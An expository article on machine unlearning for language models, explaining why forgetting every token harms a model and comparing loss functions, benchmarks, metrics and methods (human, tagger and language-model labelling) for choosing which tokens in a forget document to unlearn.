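# Choosing which tokens in a forget document a language model should unlearn

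## Why forgetting every token damages a model

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, the unwanted knowledge is typically a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book or instructions for causing harm. Developers remove it with a short extra round of training on documents that contain it, called the forget set. A second collection, the retain set, holds texts on which the model's behavior should not change. The exact solution would be to delete the forget set from the original training data and train again, but that is far too expensive for a modern model, so researchers look for cheaper procedures that produce a model close to the retrained one.

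A document in the forget set consists mostly of ordinary language. A biography contains a name, a few places and dates, and many words like "was" and "in". Language models handle text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the usual unlearning procedures push down the probability of every token in the document. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* that a model then unlearns words such as "that" and "she" along with the unwanted knowledge. Token selection aims to find the target tokens, which carry that knowledge, and leave the ordinary tokens alone.

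### Training, one token at a time

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training adjusts the model so that the token which actually comes next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is the average over positions of the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

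Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A token adds nothing to the loss if its probability is 1, and 4.6 if its probability is 0.01. For question-answer data, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over the answer tokens only.

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where and when was Mara Velling born?" and the answer "Mara Velling was born in Tallinn in 1961." If each word is one token and the full stop is another, the answer has nine tokens. The table gives made-up probabilities for the original model, which was trained on the sentence, and for a model that was not. Both models give the name a high probability because the question contains it.

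| Token | Original model | Model that never saw the text | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Velling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| born | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| in | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Tallinn | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| in | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1961 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 3.75 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Summed over the sentence, the two models differ by 8.76 in loss, and "Tallinn" and "1961" account for 8.25 of that. The loss on the second "in" differs a little, since a model not trained on the text might just as well end the sentence after the city or add a country. The other six tokens hardly differ. An ideal unlearning procedure would therefore greatly change the probabilities of "Tallinn" and "1961" and leave the rest roughly as they are. A procedure that treats the sentence as one block acts on the loss of all nine tokens,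 including the seven ordinary ones.

### Three standard losses

The oldest and simplest method runs training in reverse. Write $L(S;\theta)$ for the average loss over a set of texts $S$, with $F$ for the forget set and $R$ for the retain set. Gradient ascent minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L(F;\theta)$$

so that every step makes the forget text less probable. (The gradient is the direction in parameter space along which a loss rises fastest. Ordinary training steps against it, gradient ascent along it.) Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, favoured the method because it needs only examples of what the model should not write, and because they expected a large model to tolerate such rough handling better than a small classifier would.

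Gradient difference adds a second term that holds the model in place elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L(F;\theta) + L(R;\theta)$$

The forget loss suppresses the forget set, and the retain loss preserves behaviour on the retain set. Nearly every later method uses both. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for each forget example, to keep the computation proportional to the size of the forget set.

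Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget loss itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected half:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

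The symbol $\mathbb{E}_F$ is an average over the forget set, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the current model's probability for the whole answer $y$ to the question $x$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a factor

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

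which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than it used to be. When $\beta$ approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

The brake $W$ is a single factor for the whole answer, so it scales the push on "was" and the push on "Tallinn" equally, whatever the value of $\beta$. For the Velling sentence, the nine probabilities multiply to about 0.61 under the original model and about 0.0001 under the model that never saw it. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.1$ in its comparison of methods. With that value, $W$ has fallen only from 1 to 0.59 when the answer's probability reaches its target of 0.0001. A larger $\beta$ makes $W$ fall much sooner.

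### Why the push grows, and where it lands

A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct token $y$, then $p_y = e^{z_y}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y$$

Ordinary training raises a token's logit $z_y$ in proportion to $1-p_y$, so the updates shrink as its probability $p_y$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers $z_y$ in proportion to the same quantity, so the updates grow as the token becomes less likely, and the rule doesn't stop them once the token has been forgotten enough. For "was", $1-p_y$ is 0.05 at the start, 0.5 once the probability has dropped to a half, and 0.98 when it has dropped to 0.02.

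The first step on the Velling sentence is fairly well targeted. The original model gives "1961" and "Tallinn" the lowest probabilities, so these two tokens receive 0.25 of the total push of 0.47, a little over half. Later steps are less well targeted because, as the probabilities of all nine tokens fall, the push on each approaches 1, and the seven ordinary tokens end up with seven ninths of the total.

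*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same feedback in terms of the probability instead of the logit. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1/p$ times the gradient of $p$, and $1/p$ grows without limit as $p$ falls. This agrees with the logit account because $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of logit, and multiplying that by $1/p$ leaves $1-p$. The gradient on the token's logit is therefore bounded, but it does not shrink toward zero as $p$ falls. Zhang and colleagues proved a consequence of this in a simplified setting, logistic regression with nearly unrelated inputs. The parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

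None of this would matter much if the model stored each sentence separately. It does not, and the last layer of the network is the easiest place to see the consequence. The logit of "was" is the product of two lists of numbers: a vector $u_{\text{was}}$ that belongs to the token, and a vector $h$, the hidden state, that the network computes from the preceding text. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes $u_{\text{was}}$ by $-\eta(1-p)\,h$. In any other text, with hidden state $h'$, the logit of "was" then falls by

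$$\eta\,(1-p)\; h\cdot h'$$

Two sentences that have just named a person and are about to state a birthplace have similar hidden states, so $h\cdot h'$ is large, and unlearning "was" in one sentence makes it less likely after every name. Unlearning "Tallinn" also lowers its logit in other sentences about birthplaces, but this does harm only where Tallinn was the right answer. Unlearning an ordinary token like "was" does more harm because that token is the right answer in almost all the sentences affected.

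The argument also applies to the whole network, not only the last layer. Wang and colleagues multiply the gradient of the unlearning loss by the gradient of the ordinary loss on other data. A negative product means that a step which improves unlearning also raises the loss on the other data. They tracked this product while a seven-billion-parameter model, Llama-2-7B, unlearned 5% of a set of invented biographies by gradient ascent over about 60 steps. The product on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000, and the product on the other data fell on a similar scale and along a similar curve, which shows that harm to other texts can be as large as the forgetting that causes it. The damage was concentrated in the early layers, which the researchers associate with general knowledge. Because they measured the loss on whole texts, the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came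 from words like "was" and how much from words like "Tallinn".

### Test beds for unlearning

In 2023, Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, to stop it from giving harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful samples had risen to around 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches the harmful answers stopped, but by then the model was also answering harmless questions with nonsense.

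Most later work uses a handful of shared benchmarks. TOFU, the source of the invented biographies above, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first train a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can't have learned about them from other training data, and training a model only on the remaining authors takes little enough compute to be practical. MUSE has two collections, one of BBC news articles and one of the Harry Potter books, with a fan encyclopedia about the books as the retain set. RWKU covers real public figures who appear in a model's general training data, and has no retain set. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures hazardous knowledge.

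Results on the first two support the arithmetic. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the TOFU data from Llama-2-7B, answers about the remaining fictitious authors got much worse, answers about real authors less so, and answers about general world facts hardly at all. This fits the product $h\cdot h'$, which predicts less harm farther from the forget set. On the news half of MUSE, Wan and colleagues measured how well the model answered questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. The original model scored 0.55, and the model scored 0.00 after gradient ascent and 0.17 when a retain loss was added. NPO alone also scored 0.00, so a milder forget loss does not always prevent this damage. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.30, but it also scored 0.37 on the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 0.64 for the original model.

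The retain loss helps so little because it raises the probability of "was" after a name in a retain text, while the forget loss lowers it in nearly the same context. However, on the 10% TOFU task, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's general usefulness, though at 5 the forgetting got worse again. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves answer templates and sentence structure while NPO removes the facts. A retrained model would also write a fluent sentence with the wrong city in it.

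### The scores

Researchers judge these models with a mixture of scores, and several of them are themselves sensitive to ordinary tokens.

ROUGE compares a generated answer with a reference answer by the words they share. The usual variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order, and its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. The answer "Mara Velling was born in Riga in 1958." matches seven of the reference's nine tokens and scores 0.78, although both facts are wrong. The MUSE figures above are ROUGE scores on answers to questions.

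Extraction strength (ES) measures how little of a text a model needs to be given to complete the rest exactly. It is defined as $\text{ES} = 1 - k/T$, where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $k$ is the length of the shortest opening from which the model's most probable continuation reproduces the remainder. After unlearning, ES should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. The original model completes the Velling sentence from the question alone, so its ES is 1. The model that never saw the text needs everything up to and including "1961" and can add only the full stop, so its ES is 0.11. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Learning What to Forget* that requiring an exact match is a weakness, because a model that gives the city and the year correctly but ends with an exclamation mark would have an ES of 0, the same as a model that gets everything wrong.

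TOFU's truth ratio is the average probability that the model gives to several false answers, phrased like the true one, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true answer, with each probability adjusted for length. A high ratio on the forget set is a sign of forgetting. Maini and colleagues define "forget quality" by comparing the truth ratios on the forget set for the unlearned model with those for a model trained only on the retain set. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 conventionally counts as success, since the test has then failed to tell the two models apart.

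Yüce and colleagues use the same two words for something else. In their evaluation a second language model acts as judge and grades each answer for whether it contains the right content. On the forget set they keep the worst case, the highest grade that any rewording of the question obtains, with or without related questions and answers placed before it. On the retain set they take the average over rewordings. Call the first grade $J_W$ and the second $J_{\text{AVG}}$, and mark the original model's grades "orig". Then

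$$\text{FQ} = \left[1-\frac{J_W}{J_W^{\text{orig}}}\right]_+ \qquad \text{RD} = \left[1-\frac{J_{\text{AVG}}}{J_{\text{AVG}}^{\text{orig}}}\right]_+ \qquad \text{UQ} = [\text{FQ}-\text{RD}]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. FQ is forget quality, RD retain degradation and UQ unlearning quality, and all three usually appear as percentages. A forget quality of 0.9 in the TOFU sense is a p-value and means that a test found no difference from a retrained model. A forget quality of 90 in the judge's sense means that the worst-case grade fell by 90%. Neither number can stand in for the other, so it is safest to say "TOFU's forget quality" for the p-value and "judged forget quality" for the fall in the grade.

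By the judge's scores, the standard losses seem to do considerable damage to what the model should retain. Yüce and colleagues tested them on a batch of ten public figures from RWKU, with ten other people as the retain set. Gradient difference scored 81.9 for forget quality and 36.7 for retain degradation. NPO scored 47.6 and 39.1, which leaves a UQ of 8.5. These are single runs, and the judge is fallible, though it agreed with human graders on about 96% of a sample of 440 answers.

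### A weight for every token

The remedy that token selection proposes is to give each token in the forget set its own weight, usually between 0 and 1, and multiply that token's forget loss by it. In the notation of Yüce and colleagues, slightly simplified, the training objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) = \sum_{x\in R}\sum_{t}\ell_r(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta) \;+\; \sum_{x\in F}\sum_{t} z_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

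with $\ell_r$ the retain loss on one token, $\ell_f$ the forget loss on one token, and $z_{x,t}$ the weight of the token at position $t$ of text $x$. If every weight is 1 and $\ell_f$ is $\log p$, this is gradient difference again, apart from the averaging. With a weight of 1 on "Tallinn" and "1961" and 0 on the other seven tokens, the direct push on "was" vanishes. Weights that are only 0 or 1 make a hard selection, and weights that vary continuously make a soft weighting.

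NPO does not fit this form because its loss depends on the whole answer's probability and is not a sum over tokens. But the log of the ratio $p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is a sum of per-token log-ratios, so Yüce and colleagues multiply each one by its token's weight and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. In the Velling sentence, the brake would then depend only on how far the probabilities of "Tallinn" and "1961" had fallen.

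A weight of zero does not fully protect a token. Updates for "Tallinn" still change parameters that the network uses to predict "was", and plain gradient ascent pushes harder on "Tallinn" as its probability falls, so it over-forgets even with correct labels. A saturated loss, which pushes more weakly as the probability drops, over-forgets much less. The weights also apply to positions rather than words. For example, the sentence about Mara Velling contains "in" twice, and only the second depends on having seen the text.

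## Deciding what to forget and marking it by hand, tagger or language model

Researchers have to decide what the model should forget before they can weight tokens. For the Velling sentence, someone has to decide that the birthplace and birth year must go while the name and grammar may stay. Researchers make this decision in different ways, often in a sentence or two, and it determines which tokens count as correct in every later experiment.

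### What counts as a target

Some researchers use a policy on sensitive information to choose which tokens to unlearn. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, target spans that pose a privacy risk, such as email addresses, to reduce the leakage of private data. Their method, SeUL, applies gradient ascent only to those spans. A developer could use a different policy, such as one that targets toxic words. A policy gives a reason for every deletion, but a person or program has to interpret it for each text.

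Another criterion is where the information comes from. A token is then a target if the model can predict it only because it trained on the forget set. Wan and colleagues call such tokens forget-specific. Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), the framework in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025), uses a looser version. Its "general words" are function words and common phrases, which appear often in both the forget set and the retain set, and its "unwanted words" carry the specific private or copyrighted content. Origin is a useful criterion for copyright, because a sentence from a novel need not contain anything sensitive. But a token's label then depends on which other texts the researchers use for comparison.

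For question-answer data, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, count a sensitive attribute as a target only if the answer introduces it. Their reasoning is that the user supplied whatever the question contains, while an attribute found only in the answer must have come from the model's memory. They then look for the smallest set of facts whose removal stops the disclosure. Let $A$ be the answer to question $Q$, treated as a set of facts, and let $V$ be a check that returns 1 if an answer discloses nothing sensitive and 0 if it does. The target set $F^*$ is the smallest one that satisfies

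$$V(Q, A\setminus F^*) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V\big(Q, A\setminus (F^*\setminus\{f\})\big) = 0 \;\text{ for every } f\in F^*$$

In the Velling answer, $F^*$ contains the birthplace and the birth year. Without them the answer discloses nothing, but restoring either one would disclose something.

Other criteria are based on meaning alone. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels a token as important if it is essential to the overall meaning of the text. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) looks for "informative" tokens, which carry the core content of the answer, and treats function words and words repeated from the question as structural. Neither criterion accounts for privacy. This makes little difference on TOFU, where every fact about a fictitious author in the forget set is meant to be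 forgotten, but a document about a real person also contains facts that nobody wants removed.

### Names, neighbouring facts and aliases

The Velling question already contains the name "Mara Velling". A policy that lists personal names as sensitive covers both tokens, but suppressing them in this answer does little for privacy, because even a model that was never trained on the sentence can copy them from the question. Suppressing them would also weaken the model's ability to repeat names from a user's question, which it needs for questions about other people. The answer-only criterion therefore leaves the name unmarked.

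An author's name becomes a target when the question asks for it. One TOFU question gives an author's birthplace, birth date and genre and asks for the full name. The answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", and only the name needs to be forgotten. The same words are ordinary tokens in most other answers about her, so a fixed list of forbidden words cannot identify the targets.

Researchers who state the answer-only policy do not always follow it. Cong and colleagues give the example question "What is the significance of the address 76218 Walter Village for Isabella Marquez?", with the answer that it is her home and an inspiration for her novels. The question already contains the address, and the new information is that she lives there. Yet they mark the address as the sensitive value, and their replacement answer still describes it as a private residence that inspires her work.

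Another difficulty arises when a safe fact appears beside a private one. Suppose the answer read "Mara Velling was born in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, in 1961." A privacy policy would leave "the capital of Estonia" unmarked. A rule that marked everything missing from the question would mark it, which is why Cong and colleagues also require the attribute to be sensitive. Under the origin criterion, the result depends on the comparison texts. If none of them mentions Estonia, the phrase looks specific to the forget set even though it is general geography.

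Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by mixing general knowledge into their personal data and asking for its deletion, so that the model loses the general knowledge too. To simulate the attack, they added sentences such as "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every text in the forget set before unlearning. After gradient ascent on whole texts, GPT-Neo 1.3B continued "Trump is the 45th" with a phrase about Black voters and Election Day. After SeUL, it still continued with "president of the United States". This example illustrates the risk, but one prompt is not enough to measure it.

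Leaving a safe fact in place can also reveal what the model should forget. If the answer said that Mara Velling "was born in the capital of Estonia", each word would be harmless on its own, but the phrase would give away the city. The definition of $F^*$ handles this case because it works with facts instead of words. It is ambiguous when two facts disclose something only in combination. If an answer states that Velling is Estonian and that she was born in her country's capital, removing either fact hides the city. There are then two smallest sets, and the definition doesn't determine which to choose.

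Aliases are the easiest of these cases to miss. Tallinn was formerly called Reval. If one answer in the forget set contains "Tallinn" and another contains "Reval", a policy on birthplaces covers both, but a search for "Tallinn" finds only one. The answer-only rule can also make the opposite error. If the question contains "Reval" and the answer contains "Tallinn", a literal comparison treats the city as new information even though the user supplied it.

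### Four ways of marking the same texts

SeUL tests four ways of finding the targets on the same 50 texts, so the methods can be compared directly. The texts came from a set of 200-token excerpts of the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

The cheapest way, which they call online selection, uses only the model that is about to unlearn. It rests on the assumption that private details are not common knowledge, so the model should find them relatively hard to predict. The rule marks every token whose log-probability under the original model $\theta_0$ falls below a threshold:

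$$\log p_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) < \alpha$$

The threshold $\alpha$ can be a fixed number or the average log-probability of the tokens in that text. The rule also marks any token between two marked tokens that are at most two positions apart, because the middle of a name or phrase is often easy to predict from its beginning. In the Velling sentence, the average log-probability is −0.055. "Tallinn" (−0.105), the second "in" (−0.062) and "1961" (−0.163) fall below it, while "was" (−0.051) is slightly above it, so the rule marks the span "Tallinn in 1961", which is close to ideal. But some tokens always fall below the average unless all are equally probable, so with the average as its threshold, the rule marks tokens as sensitive even in a text that contains nothing private.

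Offline annotation uses ChatGPT in two stages. In the first, ChatGPT gets a few worked examples and lists the sensitive spans in a text. A program then discards any span that does not match the text exactly. In the second, ChatGPT scores each remaining span 0, 1 or 2 for sensitivity without seeing the text it came from, and the researchers drop the spans that score 0. Hiding the text stops the model from just approving its earlier choice. It also removes context that can matter, since a year is harmless in a list of dates but private after "born in".

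For the other two methods, the researchers ran an off-the-shelf named-entity recognizer, which finds names of people, places, organizations and the like, and asked two people to mark the sensitive spans by hand. They treated the human labels as correct.

| Method | Spans per text | Share of the text marked | Human spans covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 1.8 | 3.1% | – |
| Named-entity recognizer | 19.2 | 8.9% | 5.3% |
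| Online selection | 8.6 | 13.7% | 72.0% |
| Offline annotation with ChatGPT | 4.5 | 9.5% | 75.1% |

The recognizer marked the most spans but almost none of those that people considered sensitive. One of the texts is a software licence with an email address in front of it. Online selection and ChatGPT both marked the address, while the recognizer mainly marked possible entities in the licence.

Coverage alone makes the two better methods look more accurate than they are, because it doesn't count the tokens they mark unnecessarily. The human annotators marked 3.1% of the text. Even if online selection had caught all of that, more than three quarters of the tokens it marked would be ones the annotators left unmarked. For ChatGPT, the share would be at least two thirds. The human labels are also uncertain, since they cover only 50 texts and the paper doesn't report how often the two annotators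 agreed.

The researchers also tested whether better labels improve unlearning in the smallest model, GPT-Neo 125M. They measured damage by the model's perplexity on ordinary dialogues, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Perplexity was 43.6 before unlearning, 539.1 after gradient ascent on whole texts, 179.8 with online selection and 102.4 with ChatGPT's labels. The comparison with online selection somewhat favours ChatGPT, because its labels also defined the sensitive-token scores that the researchers used to decide when to stop. Unlearning with ChatGPT's labels reached the stopping point after an average of 13.0 passes over the data, against 16.2 for online selection.

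### Labels made by hand

Yang and colleagues made the most widely reused set of human labels while developing SatImp, a scheme that weights tokens by the model's confidence. They wanted labels that did not depend on the model, so they marked every token in the TOFU data as important or unimportant. Four members of the team reviewed each item, and a label counted as accurate if at least two of them agreed with it, even if the other two did not. They describe the work as tedious and used it mainly to study which tokens matter, before moving to automatic weights.

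To test automatic weighting rules against these labels, Koh and colleagues first had to repair the published file. It stores the important words of each item as one string without spaces, and some of those words come from the question. For example, the entry for the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's full name runs together "author", "Taipei", "Taiwan", her birth date, "leadership" and her name, although only the name belongs to the answer's content. They wrote a program that matches each string against the question and answer from left to right, restores the word boundaries and maps the result back to tokens.

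The program mislabeled some words. In one book title, the word "Immutable" had lost a letter in the file, so the program recovered two fragments. In another item, it treated the first letters of "acknowledge" and "appreciate" as the article "a" and cut them off. Koh and colleagues corrected both items by hand. In a third, the file listed "father" out of order, and the program marked the fragments "ther" and "the" instead. If a test treats the labels as correct, each of these clerical faults counts as an error by the method being tested.

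Disagreements about which words to mark are a deeper problem than typos. One TOFU question asks for the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents, and the answer is that her mother was a waiter/waitress and her father an optometrist. Yang and colleagues marked "mother" and "father" along with the two jobs. Zhou and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to treat "father" and "mother" as context when the question asks about parents' occupations, and to mark only the occupations.

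Answers that explain something are harder still to mark, because they may contain no name, date or place. Another TOFU question is how Hsiao Yun-Hwa would advise aspiring leadership authors, and the answer is that they should draw lessons from their own experiences and appreciate the diversity of the people they will lead. Yang and colleagues marked most of the content words, such as "draw lessons from" and "own experiences". The marked words are all ordinary, and only their combination is specific to this author.

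Koh and colleagues tried to replace the hand labels with automatic ones. They gave a model trained on all the TOFU data each question with its original answer and asked it to answer again in a single short phrase. For the question about advice, it produced "Acknowledge and appreciate individually", which omits the lessons from experience. They concluded that such labels would still need human checking and kept the hand labels by Yang and colleagues.

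The trial did show that results depend strongly on the labels. Koh and colleagues scored each weighting rule by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen informative token receives a higher weight than a randomly chosen structural one, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability scored 0.66 against the hand labels and 0.54 against the automatic ones. Their own rule, which weights tokens by the model's uncertainty, fell to 0.58 with the automatic labels but remained the best they tried.

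Cong and colleagues had two volunteers label sensitive spans in TOFU and in KnowUnDo, a dataset of realistic private information written by GPT-4. The volunteers, a computer science postgraduate and a senior researcher with experience in language processing and data governance, marked each sensitive attribute that an answer introduces. After a pilot round to agree on how to treat aliases, partial mentions and paraphrases, both labelled a shared subset. To measure agreement, the team counted two spans as a match if they overlapped, and the senior researcher settled the differences. Overlap is a lenient test, since "Tallinn" and "born in Tallinn in 1961" would match. The paper's description of the procedure does not include the size of the subset or the agreement score.

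The result for TOFU is 1,739 spans in 400 answers, or about 4.3 per answer. A later appendix describes the same 1,739 spans as the output of the "primary preprocessing pipeline", which runs on GPT-4o, and reports that the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reproduced 1,628 of them (93.6%) exactly. The paper can be read as saying that either people or GPT-4o marked the spans. If people did, the match is strong evidence that a cheap model can replace them. If GPT-4o did, the match only shows that two related models agree.

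The policy for the human annotators concerns sensitive attributes, but the GPT-4o prompt that guides training defines the fact to unlearn as the value that directly answers the question, and adds that this is "not equivalent to privacy". Both definitions select "civil engineer" in the answer to "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" They can differ on longer answers, which may contain private details unrelated to the question.

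### Noun masks and attribute matching

Grammar software can select the tokens to forget without human labelling. UNDIAL, an unlearning method by Dong and colleagues, shifts probability from the original token to the next most likely tokens. Koh and colleagues describe a variant that forgets only the tokens that spaCy, an open-source language tool, identifies as nouns or named entities, on the assumption that these hold most of the knowledge in a text. This is a hard selection, meaning each token is either included or excluded.

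In the Velling sentence, a noun mask would cover "Mara", "Velling" and "Tallinn" but probably miss "1961", because taggers usually class years as numerals. An entity mask would cover all four. Both masks would cover the name, even though the question already contains it. Koh and colleagues show the same problem on a TOFU question about the genre in which the Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote. Only the genre, "Love Inspired", is informative in the answer, but the masks also highlight her name and words such as "author".

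Koh and colleagues compared both masks with the automatic labels. The noun mask caught 58% of the informative tokens and wrongly marked 34% of the others, while the entity mask caught 34% and wrongly marked 21%. Both do only slightly better than chance. Unmarking any noun that also appears in the question would fix the repeated names, but it wouldn't help with years or with answers whose content lies in verbs and adjectives.

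String matching is more precise when the forget set comes from a database. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Its benchmark consists of fictitious people, each with a photograph and a profile of structured attributes such as name and occupation. To find the target span, the researchers search the reference answer for the attribute's value. They accept a match only at word boundaries, so that a short name does not match part of a longer word. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", the span is "Jasper Norwood".

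Once the profile exists, matching the answer against it needs no judgement and takes almost no compute. But it finds only what the profile spells out, so "1961" in the profile doesn't match "the early sixties" in the answer.

Chen and colleagues handle aliases in another part of their method, where they use a frozen copy of the original model to train the new one to say it doesn't know. They instruct the copy that the information is unavailable, but it may still complete a forgotten name once part of the name has appeared. They therefore set the probability of certain tokens to zero before training on the copy's predictions. They block the first token of every alias, and block a later token only if the text so far matches the beginning of that alias exactly, so "Norwood" is blocked after "Jasper" but not elsewhere. The same rule could extend the span search to aliases if someone supplied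 the list.

### Asking a language model, or hiding the word from one

TIF offers two identifiers, one based on ChatGPT and one on a much smaller model. For TOFU, Zhou and colleagues pasted question-answer pairs into ChatGPT-4o through its web page and asked for the words that answer each question exactly. They told it to look for proper nouns, technical terms, occupations, places and other specific details, and to leave out the author's name unless the question explicitly asks for it. In their example, the question asks for Albert Einstein's contributions, and the target words are "theory of relativity" and "quantum mechanics". For the Velling question, these instructions should yield "Tallinn" and "1961".

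A language model may give different labels each time, so Zhou and colleagues ran the same instructions three times on TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 question-answer pairs. They compared each pair of runs by the Jaccard index, the number of words that both runs marked divided by the number that either marked. The values were 0.887, 0.909 and 0.869, so about one in ten of the words marked by either run was marked by only one of them. The index measures only stability, since the runs can agree on the same mistake.

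The other identifier uses DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words. It hides one word of the answer at a time and has DistilBERT predict that word from the question and the rest of the answer. It labels the word general if DistilBERT's top prediction is correct and unwanted otherwise. Because DistilBERT was never trained on the forget set, a wrong prediction suggests that the word requires specific knowledge.

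No published run covers the Velling sentence, but the likely outcome is easy to work through:

- Hiding "was" leaves "Mara Velling … born in Tallinn in 1961", and DistilBERT should have no trouble restoring the verb. "Born" and both instances of "in" should be easy too.
- Hiding "Tallinn" leaves "was born in … in 1961". The model will probably guess a more common city, so the rule marks "Tallinn".
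- Hiding "1961" leaves a choice among many plausible years, and the rule marks it unless the guess happens to be right.
- "Mara" and "Velling" appear in the question, so DistilBERT could in principle copy them. However, it fills each gap with one item from a fixed vocabulary, which contains common words whole and rare words only in pieces. If "Velling" is not in the vocabulary, a single gap can never produce it, and the rule marks the name as unwanted.

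The second "in" shows how this differs from the comparison in the earlier table. DistilBERT uses the words on both sides, "Tallinn" and "1961", and "in" fits naturally between them. A left-to-right model uses only the preceding words, so "in" is harder for it to predict.

The rule measures how predictable a word is, which is related to how private it is but not the same. If Velling had been born in London, DistilBERT could have guessed her birthplace by luck, and the rule would have classified it as general. In "She often writes about the sea", DistilBERT might guess "also" instead of "often", and the rule would then mark a harmless adverb for forgetting.

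Zhou and colleagues compared the two identifiers on forgetting 5% of TOFU, using several unlearning losses, including their own. The ChatGPT labels consistently gave better forget quality and in most cases preserved more of the model's general usefulness. This fits the analysis above, since the ChatGPT instructions refer directly to the question, while DistilBERT only tests whether a word is guessable.

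They used DistilBERT alone on the MUSE data. A single sample in the Harry Potter half has about 175,000 words, or more than 200,000 tokens, and ChatGPT-4o could take only 128,000 tokens at a time. They thought stable, consistent labels would be hard to get under that limit. Splitting the books into chapters would get around it, but the criterion "which words answer the question" has no obvious meaning in a novel, so someone would first have to write a new one.

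### Cost and privacy

Labelling tokens with a model usually takes little computing time. Zhou and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o labelled the TOFU data in several minutes and that DistilBERT needed a few hours for MUSE on a server with H100 graphics processors. Cong and colleagues call an outside model twice for each forget example, once to extract the facts and once to write a safe replacement answer, and they can run the calls in parallel and store the results. Labelling by hand takes much more work. If four reviewers each read the 400 question-answer pairs in TOFU's largest forget set, they do 1,600 readings. This is feasible once, for a benchmark, but hardly for a company that receives deletion requests every day. As a minimum, Zhou and colleagues suggest exempting function words such as "the" and "is", which requires only a word list.

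A cheap labelling method can still be the wrong choice if its labels follow a different criterion from the one the deletion request implies. In SeUL, ChatGPT's labels covered 75% of the human spans but marked three times as much text as the human annotators did. In TIF, repeated runs with the same instructions disagreed on about a tenth of the words. It would be sensible to have a program propose spans and a person check a sample against the written policy. If the person keeps rejecting the same kind of span, the instructions need changing.

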